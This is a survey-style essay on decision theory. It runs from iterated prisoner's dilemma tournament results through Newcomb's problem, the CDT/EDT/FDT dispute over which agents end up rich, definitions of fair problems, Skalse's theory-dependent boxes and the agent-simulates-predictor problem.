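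Tit for tat was still the most frequent winner when Knight and colleagues added one to four newer programs to the original field, taking between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on how many they added. It did much worse when they added all 209 of the newer programs in a public library. The winner of that tournament was a program evolved by an algorithm, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th.

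Errors can also change the rankings. In the original field, when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Tit for tat had won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread the previous move, but that rerun involved a different kind of error and different opponents. Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman likewise conclude in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs.

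For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran about 45,600 tournaments, each among a random group of 3 to 195 programs from a collection of 195. Some tournaments had matches of fixed length, some had random errors, some ended each match with a set probability after every round, and some combined errors with random endings. No program did well in all of these conditions. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), reports that tit for tat's median finish in the fixed-length, error-free tournaments was about a third of the way down the field.

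In those tournaments, programs that kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation tended to rank higher, and programs quick to offer cooperation after mutual defection tended to rank lower. When errors were possible, programs that cooperated more than average did worse. Glynatsi and colleagues keep some of Axelrod's advice, such as not defecting first when matches are long or free of errors. They reject his warnings against envy and cleverness, because many winners exploited weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones.

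They also recommend matching the average rate of cooperation in the population, which most winners did. This is hard to follow, because a program can observe only the match it is playing. The success of the clever programs also needs qualifying, because ten of the top fifteen in the fixed-length, error-free tournaments had been trained against more than 170 programs from the same library. Harper, Knight and colleagues trained these ten for *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). The ten programs show how well an agent can do when she knows roughly whom she will meet, which is information that Axelrod's proof assumes she lacks.

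The chance of meeting again mattered in the tournaments, as it did in the algebra. After each round, the match ended with probability p, which corresponds to 1 − w. When Glynatsi and Knight let p take any value from 0 to 1, so that many matches were very short, the constant defector had the second-best median rank of all 195 programs. When they considered only tournaments with p below 0.1, it was no longer among the leaders, and one of the strongest performers was Grudger, the library's name for Grim.

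## Newcomb's problem: does the predictor punish rational agents?

In a repeated game, the other player sees a move and then rewards or punishes it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and sets the reward before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

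An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. His forecasts are right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

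| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If she takes one box, it is full with probability 0.99, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take one box. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

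The two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whether or not the million is there. CDT therefore recommends taking both, just as it recommends defecting against a psychological twin.

According to Scientific American (1974), readers commonly objected that the dominance argument assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which they are not in Newcomb's problem. That objection was correct about the driver whose lock prevented thefts but not about the one whose lock was useless, so a statistical connection between acts and states doesn't always undermine the argument.

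Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, state the principle that causal theorists usually rely on. An act causally dominates another if it does better in each of a set of states that the agent knows she cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, she knows she cannot influence what is in the boxes, but she can influence whether the forecast is right, as in the case of the gang with the tow truck.

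Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly on what it is. According to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

### Why two-boxers are not rich

Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011) defend this challenge in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. One-boxing has the higher average return, and everybody can see this before choosing. CDT thus commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse, and Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational.

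In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the causal theorist David Lewis gave the standard answer, which is that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because it wasn't there when they chose. He says the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Lewis was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if someone good at predicting behaviour richly rewards predicted irrationality. James Joyce defended the same view in 1999.

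Wells illustrates this answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The boxes are as before, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take two. One-boxers will be much richer on average because of their eye color, though each of them has thrown away $1,000. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property get the offer of a million, just as blue-eyed people did.

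EDT treats the two cases differently. An agent normally knows the colour of her own eyes, so taking one box would tell her nothing new about them, and EDT also recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is good evidence about it. The eye-colour example still shows that a difference in wealth alone doesn't prove a difference in rationality.

Wells accepts some such comparisons. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Since everyone faces the same odds, the second group does worse only because of its own choices.

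Lewis conceded that his answer gives one-boxers no reason to change their minds. He had hoped both sides could agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be, but evidential theorists can consistently deny this. To see why, suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million for anyone whose choice he expects to be irrational according to EDT.

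- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, one-boxers can expect the million and two-boxers cannot. EDT then recommends one-boxing.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers can expect the million as well as the thousand. EDT then recommends two-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then $1,000 better, so EDT is not indifferent.

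Each supposition contradicts itself, so no predictor can carry out this policy. If an evidential agent is convinced that an act will bring a large reward, that act is the right one by her standard, and only a surprise could make her poor for choosing it. This protection applies only to rewards for acts. If a mind reader pays only people who don't follow EDT, no act will earn an evidential agent the money.

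Some one-boxers reject the premise that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to win the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, borrows a type of story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in debates about free will. Jones is about to vote for Obama or McCain by pressing a button. Black, who wants Obama to win, has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a neural pattern that must be present whenever Jones is about to choose McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Philosophers who tell such stories typically say that Black deprived Jones of any opportunity to vote for McCain.

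Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Button O pays Jones $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede pressing M, Black makes both buttons pay an extra million. Again the pattern never appears, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing O corresponds to taking both boxes. Black never interferes with Jones's choice of button, so Jones had an opportunity to press M. But if Black took away the opportunity to vote for McCain in the voting case, he also took away the opportunity to press M without getting a million in this one. If so, Jones had an opportunity to get the million.

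Ahmed presents this as a conditional, so a two-boxer can avoid the conclusion by saying that Jones could have voted for McCain after all. Lewis's reading of "if he had pressed M" supports this reply because it holds the past fixed. On that reading, the pattern had still not appeared, and the machine would have paid Jones nothing.

### Problems that make evidential theorists poor

If average wealth settles which theory is right, it should do so in every problem. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz discusses two examples from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) do badly.

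In the first variant, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes both, whatever she sees, so she usually sees an empty box beside the $1,000. An agent who follows FDT leaves the $1,000 and usually finds the million. She can then ask the evidential theorist why she isn't rich, the question evidential theorists ask two-boxers in the original problem. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, gives the evidential theorist's likely answer, which is that she and the millionaire saw different things and so weren't making the same choice. The two-boxer replies that the same reasoning applies to the original problem, because she and the one-boxer had different amounts of money in front of them.

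The second example is a bet on a baseball game that the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before an EDT agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. Whichever she hears, she prefers the Red Sox, since she would gain $2 instead of $1 if she wins and lose $1 instead of $2 if she loses. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents on average, while a causal agent always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average.

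Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong set of bets. According to Schwarz, Ahmed holds that an outcome is foreseeable only relative to what the agent knows when she chooses. Once she knows that her bet will win, betting on the Red Sox foreseeably pays more. Schwarz accepts this as a definition but asks why anyone should judge a theory by it. Doing so amounts to judging decisions by their expected value given the act, which is EDT's own standard.

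Wells designed a more elaborate case to avoid the complaint about unequal opportunity. In it, a coin toss alone determines whether the box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. A predictor then forecasts whether the agent will take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. He turns a light on if the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise, he tosses another coin to set the light. She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

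Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sign that it holds the check, so an agent who pays is certain to gain $3,000, while one who takes the box for free can expect to gain about $2,667. If the light is off, an agent who pays can expect to lose about $3,667, while one who takes the box for free is certain to lose $4,000. An evidential agent who looks at the light will therefore pay in both cases, and before looking she can expect to lose $2,000 by doing so. So she gives up $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

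In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells described no decision problem in which the claim holds. He distinguishes four problems that the example could generate and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each. The agents start from different positions because each knows which theory she will follow after seeing the light. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson finds this reply hard to reconcile with the original argument, because the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations. A two-boxer expects an empty box and a one-boxer expects a full one.

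Weatherson's own example avoids the difficulty. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. She says "up" or "down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted her strategy, meaning what she would say after heads and after tails. If he can't infer the result from her word, or if he predicted she would never say it, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows.

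| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential agent reasons that if she says "down", the demon will have expected it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "up", he will have expected "up" whichever way the coin landed and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average. She therefore says "down", so her answer always reveals how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over many games.

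Causal theorists disagree about this choice, because the better word after tails depends on what the demon predicted. Saying "up" is better by 12 if he predicted "up", and saying "down" is better by 4 if he predicted "down". Gallow's version of causal theory favours "up" because its possible advantage is larger. Its followers always say "up", which reveals nothing, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

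If the 400 were anything between 0 and 60, the evidential agent would end up richer. But that payoff matters only after heads, when both theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that comparisons of wealth show which theory a person would have done best to adopt beforehand. Neither EDT nor Gallow's theory requires an agent to consider that when she chooses, so such comparisons cannot be used to defend either theory. His objection does not extend to theories like FDT, which do require it.

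### Wealth that a choice creates

A causal theorist who gives up average wealth as a measure of rationality still needs to explain how rationality relates to doing well. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue looks instead at how much wealth a choice creates compared with the alternative. By this measure, taking the second box creates $1,000 and leaving it destroys $1,000. To support this, she imagines that the predictor pays the million into people's bank accounts the day before, and they then only have to choose whether to pick up $1,000 from a table. Leaving the $1,000 there does not make a one-boxer any richer.

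The one-boxer uses an example with two envelopes to show that following the two-boxer's measure can leave an agent with less money. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time. People who take X get $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, but the envelope they leave behind holds $90 on average, so they give up $70. The two-boxer's measure therefore recommends X, even though people who take X get half as much on average. She accepts this and says that people can end up poorer because they chose rationally.

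*Two-boxing is irrational* attacks her standard directly. The paper argues that once an agent thinks she will take both boxes, the only aim that could justify her choice is getting more than she would have got from one box, and that this aim is not intelligible.

Some two-boxers also think CDT goes wrong in games like the one with envelopes. Spencer and Wells describe a predictor who wants to frustrate the agent. She can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If he expects her to take one of the boxes, he puts $100 in the other, and if he expects her to take the envelope, he puts $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever she believes, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more under CDT. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, though people who choose a box usually find nothing in it.

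Lewis's answer is much weaker here, because the $40 was available to everyone, whatever the predictor expected. Spencer and Wells say that the agent should take the envelope, and they reject the causal dominance principle, but they still favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under their replacement principle, the rational choice is the option that will actually bring the most, provided the agent is in a position to be guided by that fact. In Newcomb's problem she can know that taking both boxes will bring the most, but in the frustrating game she can't tell which box is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also construct a single choice in which a causal agent willingly accepts a loss on average.

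### How the predictor does it

The most recent defence of two-boxing makes the answer depend on how the predictor works. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames the long disagreement on people's failure to imagine the problem concretely. A predictor who relied on ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but Neal thinks two-boxing is then plainly right.

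Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. He adds that the simulation would be conscious if functionalism is true, meaning that running the right processes is enough for consciousness. The agent could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real participant to have the money. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000, or $500,000. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000, an expected loss of ½ × $1,000, or $500. The expected gain is larger, so CDT recommends taking one box.

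So Neal can say that CDT gives the right answer in both versions. This will be less welcome to two-boxers who want the agent to take both boxes however good the prediction is. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, raise a related problem. CDT and EDT agree if declining the $1,000 counts as causing the predictor to have put in the million, and causal theorists face a dilemma over whether to allow that it might.

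FDT recommends one-boxing without assuming that the agent might be a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 even if their designs differ, so someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows. An FDT agent sees her choice and an accurate prediction of it as linked in the same way. The link is weaker but still exists if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes.

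### The alphabet rule and fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor can make a bad rule look good, for example by rewarding people who always pick the alphabetically first act. These people would be the richest in that predictor's problem, but if offered a choice between "accept $10" and "take $100", they would accept $10. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem makes one-boxing look good in the same way.

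FDT's defenders make two replies. First, the alphabet rule does badly in most other problems, so when it wins once, it is reasonable to blame the problem. They think EDT has a similar flaw, because it tells people to give up harmless smoking in the lesion case. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, so its critics can't point to that failure. Second, dismissing FDT on the ground that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

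They also reply that Newcomb's problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". The predictor pays anyone he expects to take one box, whether from habit, superstition or a study of decision theory. In the alphabet problem, by contrast, a person who picks the first act because she wants the prize doesn't get it, since she isn't following the rule.

They also point out that a causal agent who could bind herself before the forecast would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. She would not commit to giving up smoking, because that would do nothing about the lesion. They conclude that the two cases must differ in some relevant way. Schwarz, who takes both boxes, agrees about the commitment but replies that Newcomb's problem doesn't offer one, because the agent chooses only after the forecast.

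This distinction leads to the idea of a fair problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares define as one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an entry in an online reference work, defines it as one where payoffs depend only on an agent's choices and policies, and not directly on her algorithm. For example, paying $10 to any agent who chooses X is fair, but paying only those who choose X because of its place in the alphabet is unfair.

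Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory wins in all settings, so they claim only that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems. Their evidence is that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This is not a proof, which would need a formal definition of fairness that they lack. For example, they find it hard to say whether a problem that involves a copy of the agent is fair.

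The forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses a symmetry argument to defend the restriction to fair problems. Suppose a trickster pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and offers everyone another $1,000. A CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and an FDT agent with $1,000. If a second trickster rewards one-boxers instead, the sums are reversed. If the two problems are given equal weight, they cancel out, and the theories can be compared on fair problems alone. The argument depends on those equal weights, which are a guess about the world. Someone who expected to meet the first trickster more often would have no reason to accept them.

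One commenter on the post objects that other reasonable definitions of fairness exclude Newcomb's problem. The commenter argues that the most useful act is the one with the best effects, and that the predictor penalises exactly the people who choose it. On this definition, Newcomb's problem is as biased as a prize for choosing by alphabetical order, while an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is fair.

Each definition favours one side of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition requires counting a forecast as part of the agent's behaviour. Strictly, it isn't, because two people who both take one box can leave with different amounts if the predictor is wrong about one of them. Treating an accurate forecast as equivalent to the act comes close to assuming the claim that FDT accepts and CDT rejects.

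Accuracy alone cannot show whether a problem is fair in this sense, because it also matters how the forecast is made. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people happened to take one box and 99% of others happened to take two. An observer who filled the boxes by eye colour would be as accurate as Newcomb's predictor, but he would be rewarding eye colour. Wells's brain scan is harder to classify. It may count as a prediction of the agent's choice if the neural property is part of how she decides, but it looks more like eye colour if the property is only a side effect.

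The commenter's definition assumes that an act is best because of its effects. It excludes any problem in which a predictor penalises people for following CDT's advice, so a good record for CDT in the remaining problems would prove little. A follower of the alphabet rule could defend that rule in the same way, by calling any problem that penalises the first act on the list unfair.

Wells's requirement of equal opportunities is less neutral than it sounds, because someone has to decide which opportunities must be equal. Schwarz would compare only agents who face the same circumstances outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box, and in that comparison two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. Ahmed would compare agents who have the same information, in which case one-boxers win. Followers of FDT go further and group together people who see different things in transparent boxes.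 Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his own standard in a way an opponent would have to accept, and says that the others cannot do so for theirs.

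## Boxes filled by consulting the decision theory itself

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to learn something about the person who will choose. Skalse describes a problem in which whoever fills the boxes needs to know only a decision theory, and uses this problem to argue that no theory can do at least as well as every rival in every fair problem.

The following problem can be posed for any decision theory X. An agent may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and it is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 if X does not. The agent knows these rules. Whatever X permits, followers of some rival theory Y do better.

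| What X permits | Opaque box | X's follower gets | What Y recommends | Y's follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible box | $2,000 | $1,000 | The opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | The visible box | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | The visible box | $1,000 |

In the last case, a follower of X who takes the visible box does as well as anyone. But X also permits her to take the opaque box, which is empty, so following X does not guarantee her the $1,000. If she takes the opaque box with probability p, she gets (1 − p) × $1,000 on average.

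Someone could amend X to require its followers to take the visible box in this problem. The amended theory is safe here, but it is also a decision theory, so someone else can fill a new pair of boxes by consulting it, and one of the three rows will apply again.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act, but some theories don't. Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism permits only acts that still look best once the agent has decided on them, and in some problems no act meets that condition. If X permitted neither box, the opaque one would hold $2,000, but X's followers would have no advice about whether to take it.

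### What the familiar theories recommend

Suppose someone fills the boxes by consulting EDT, and an agent knows that she will do only what EDT permits. Before working out what it permits, she reasons that taking the opaque box would be a sure sign that EDT permits taking it, and therefore that it is empty. The visible box is worth $1,000, so she takes that. EDT therefore permits taking only the visible box, so the opaque one holds $2,000.

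If the boxes depend on FDT, an FDT agent reaches the same result by treating the contents as a consequence of FDT's output. She would get nothing if FDT output "opaque" and gets $1,000 if it outputs "visible". A CDT agent who finds either pair of boxes can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, and take the $2,000.

She does worse with boxes that depend on CDT. Let q be the probability she gives to the opaque box being full. Taking the box is worth $2,000 × q to her, so CDT permits taking it if q is at least 1/2, and then the box is empty. If q is below 1/2, CDT forbids taking it, and the box holds $2,000. If she thinks either full or empty is more likely, she is wrong. She therefore cannot have accurate beliefs about what her own theory permits.

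This gives a causal theorist one way to dismiss the example, because Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Followers of EDT and FDT cannot dismiss it this way, since they can work out exactly what is in the opaque box and still leave $2,000 behind.

### Why the setup seems fair

Someone could fill the boxes a week in advance without examining the agent or even knowing who will choose, and the contents would stay the same if the agent abandoned X overnight. Anyone who takes the opaque box gets what is in it, regardless of her reasons for taking it. The problem therefore seems to pass the usual test of fairness.

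Skalse points out that two common objections to Newcomb's problem do not apply here. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor offers one-boxers better options than two-boxers, but here everyone finds the same amounts in the boxes. Others doubt that anyone could predict people so well, but filling Skalse's boxes requires only computing what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is to follow X.

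For FDT, this last point is in dispute. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the theory depends on facts about what would be true if a computation had a different output, and that there are no such facts. If so, FDT's boxes cannot be filled, but FDT cannot give advice either, which would be a worse result for the theory than losing $1,000.

### Earlier versions with copies and simulations

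Yudkowsky and Soares had discussed a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their name for an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, but Carl, who follows CDT, and Eve, who follows EDT, might win by acting differently.

They find this game intuitively unfair to Fiona, even though it punishes people only for their acts. They suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl, but they do not know how to construct the matching game in general.

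The matching game is easy to construct for Skalse's boxes because any theory can take the place of X. Followers of EDT and FDT each get $1,000 when the boxes depend on their own theory, while a follower of CDT gets $1,000 or nothing, depending on her beliefs. FDT is unbeaten in this comparison. However, followers of each theory face boxes that depend on that theory, whereas Skalse asks whether any theory is unbeaten when everyone faces the same boxes.

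*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 forum post by the user drnickbone, describes problems much like Skalse's. TDT, or timeless decision theory, came before FDT and also recommends one-boxing. In one example, a being called Omega simulates a TDT agent choosing among ten boxes. It puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to take, breaking ties in favor of the lowest number. A TDT agent does best by choosing at random with equal odds. The money is then in box 1, and she has a 10% chance of finding it. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, her chance would fall to 0.1%.

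Another example resembles Newcomb's problem, except that Omega fills the opaque box only if a simulated TDT agent takes that box alone. A real TDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent knows that the simulated agent was not a copy of her, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

Several commenters objected that the two agents have different information. A CDT agent knows that she is not the simulated agent, but a TDT agent can't be sure of this. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she follows, whatever she decides. This makes the problem look unfair even though it satisfies the usual definition of fairness.

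One commenter discussed a version that removes this inequality. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails. It then fills the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. The CDT agent takes both boxes and the TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full only after tails. A real TDT agent therefore averages $500,000 and a real CDT agent $501,000, even though each type was equally likely to be simulated.

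She could not do better by copying the CDT agent. If she took both boxes, the simulated TDT agent would too, the opaque box would always be empty, and she would get $1,000. Another commenter noted that one-boxing is better for an agent whatever the followers of the other theory do. The gain is $499,000 in either case. The CDT agent is richer only because the TDT agent's one-boxing sometimes fills a box for the CDT agent. A third commenter distinguished winning as much as you can in such problems from winning more than anyone else.

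Amending the theory doesn't solve this problem either. Two programs could be identical except for a comment naming one Alice and the other Bob. If Omega simulated Alice, Bob could detect the difference and safely take both boxes. But Omega could simulate Bob next time. As drnickbone points out, programs that treated such differences as important might also stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

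### Could a rule exclude these boxes?

Skalse considers replying that the problem is unfair, but finds no obvious principle for excluding it. The problem is winnable, since a better choice than the one X recommends is available to everyone, including X's followers. It also doesn't reward or punish anyone directly for following a theory.

A defender of X might exclude as unfair every problem in which someone consults a decision theory to set the payoffs. But if an agent always follows X, and X permits her only one act, anyone who consults X can predict perfectly what she will do. She is then in much the same position as someone in Newcomb's problem, which FDT's defenders consider fair. Everyone else faces an ordinary choice between two boxes whose contents they can work out. The defender would have to explain why it is fair to consult a model of the agent but unfair to consult the theory she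 follows.

### Do followers of different theories face the same problem?

Another possible reply is that X's follower and Y's follower face different problems, even though they stand in front of the same boxes. If X's follower imagines taking the opaque box, she infers that X permits this and that the box is empty. Y's follower can't infer anything about X from her own act. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent.

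- They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and acts, and the acts have the same consequences and utilities.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Agents in physically equivalent situations usually observe the same things and so form the same beliefs. Here the situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but if the agents know which theory they follow, their beliefs differ, so the situations are not epistemically equivalent. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, there is no single problem in which Y beats X.

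Skalse notes that this standard would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent who knows her theory can predict that she will take one box, and infer that it is probably full. A causal agent can likewise infer that hers is probably empty. Since their beliefs differ, the evidential agent's million would not show that EDT is better than CDT. Using this reply to defend FDT against Skalse therefore weakens the argument that FDT agents' greater wealth in Newcomb's problem supports FDT. The comparison would meet the standard only if the agents could not predict their own choices.

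Taken literally, the standard excludes far more than Skalse mentions. "I follow EDT" is a proposition, and agents who know that they follow different theories assign it different probabilities. The standard would therefore rule out comparing them even on ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

A narrower standard would require the agents to agree only on the probability of each state given each act. This would allow the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where both agents accept that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if they take only that box. It would exclude Skalse's boxes, because the agents disagree about how likely the opaque box is to be empty if they take it.

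A causal theorist has no reason to accept this, because EDT evaluates acts by exactly these probabilities. She would ask whether the agents agree on what is in the boxes, since neither can influence that. This standard gives the opposite results. When the boxes depend on EDT or FDT, everyone can work out that the opaque one is full, so the standard allows the comparison. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one, so it excludes the comparison. Each side can therefore choose a standard of sameness that excludes the problem in which its own theory does worse.

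### Did the poorer agent choose correctly?

Skalse also considers the reply that X gives the right advice even though a rival earns more, just as it can be right to decline a winning lottery ticket. The comparison is imperfect, because the agent in Skalse's problem has enough information to work out what is in the box. X's advice can still be defended, because its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the visible box and nothing if it recommends the opaque box.

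But Y's follower also seems to choose correctly when she takes the $2,000. The right choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows, even though both people want money and see the same boxes. Skalse does not see how to make sense of this, and suspects it amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

The reply is more convincing as an account of which theory to design than of what a person should do. A designer who must choose one output for X should choose the visible box, because the contents of the opaque box will depend on that choice. But a person facing the boxes could depart from X just this once, and the $2,000 would still be there. Skalse's problem is easy for most people, because they do not follow any decision theory exactly. They should work out what X permits and take whichever box holds more.

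### When more computing power hurts the agent

Skalse's boxes can hurt an agent because of the theory she follows, but in the problem known as "agent simulates predictor", her ability to calculate hurts her. Gary Drescher devised this version of Newcomb's problem, and Vladimir Slepnev discussed it in a 2011 forum post. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can run through his entire calculation before she chooses and find out whether the opaque box is full.

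Once she knows what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever it contains. The predictor cannot reproduce her calculation, but he can work out by general reasoning that she will take both boxes, so he leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. A weaker agent, who could not simulate him, might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, revised in 2015, makes this precise with two programs that search for mathematical proofs using two standard sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) deals with whole numbers. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

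The agent looks for a proof that one of her acts will bring her $1,001,000. If she finds none, she looks for a proof that one will bring her $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the act in the first proof she finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what she will do and fills the opaque box only if he proves that she will take it alone.

In one version, the predictor can search all proofs in PA, while the agent can search only proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The agent can prove that she will take one box if and only if the predictor proves that she will. This rules out getting $1,001,000, because if she took both boxes, the predictor would not have filled the opaque one. She then finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so she takes one box. The predictor can prove that she will do this by tracing her calculation, so the opaque box is full.

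The other version swaps their abilities. The agent can search all proofs in PA, while the predictor can search only proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. Since his search is finite, she can follow it to the end. If the box is full, she finds a proof that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, she finds that taking both pays $1,000 and that nothing pays more. She takes both in either case, and he proves that she will, so the box is empty.

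The swap gives the agent more computing power but weaker axioms, so her loss can't be blamed on computing power alone. A commenter on the post notes that she also cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that one could argue she is right to take both boxes if she has no assurance that his reasoning is sound. The commenter still finds it worrying that she can prove that taking one box pays nothing but cannot prove that it pays $1,000,000.

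Whether the problem is fair depends on what counts as rewarding a procedure. The predictor pays for one-boxing however the agent arrives at it, so by his own rule the problem is as fair as Newcomb's. But he can follow only some kinds of reasoning. He can easily predict an agent who quickly decides to take one box. If another agent reaches the same decision after a very long calculation, the predictor may be unable to prove that it will do so, and will then leave the box empty. The two agents then receive different amounts for the same act because of how they reached it.

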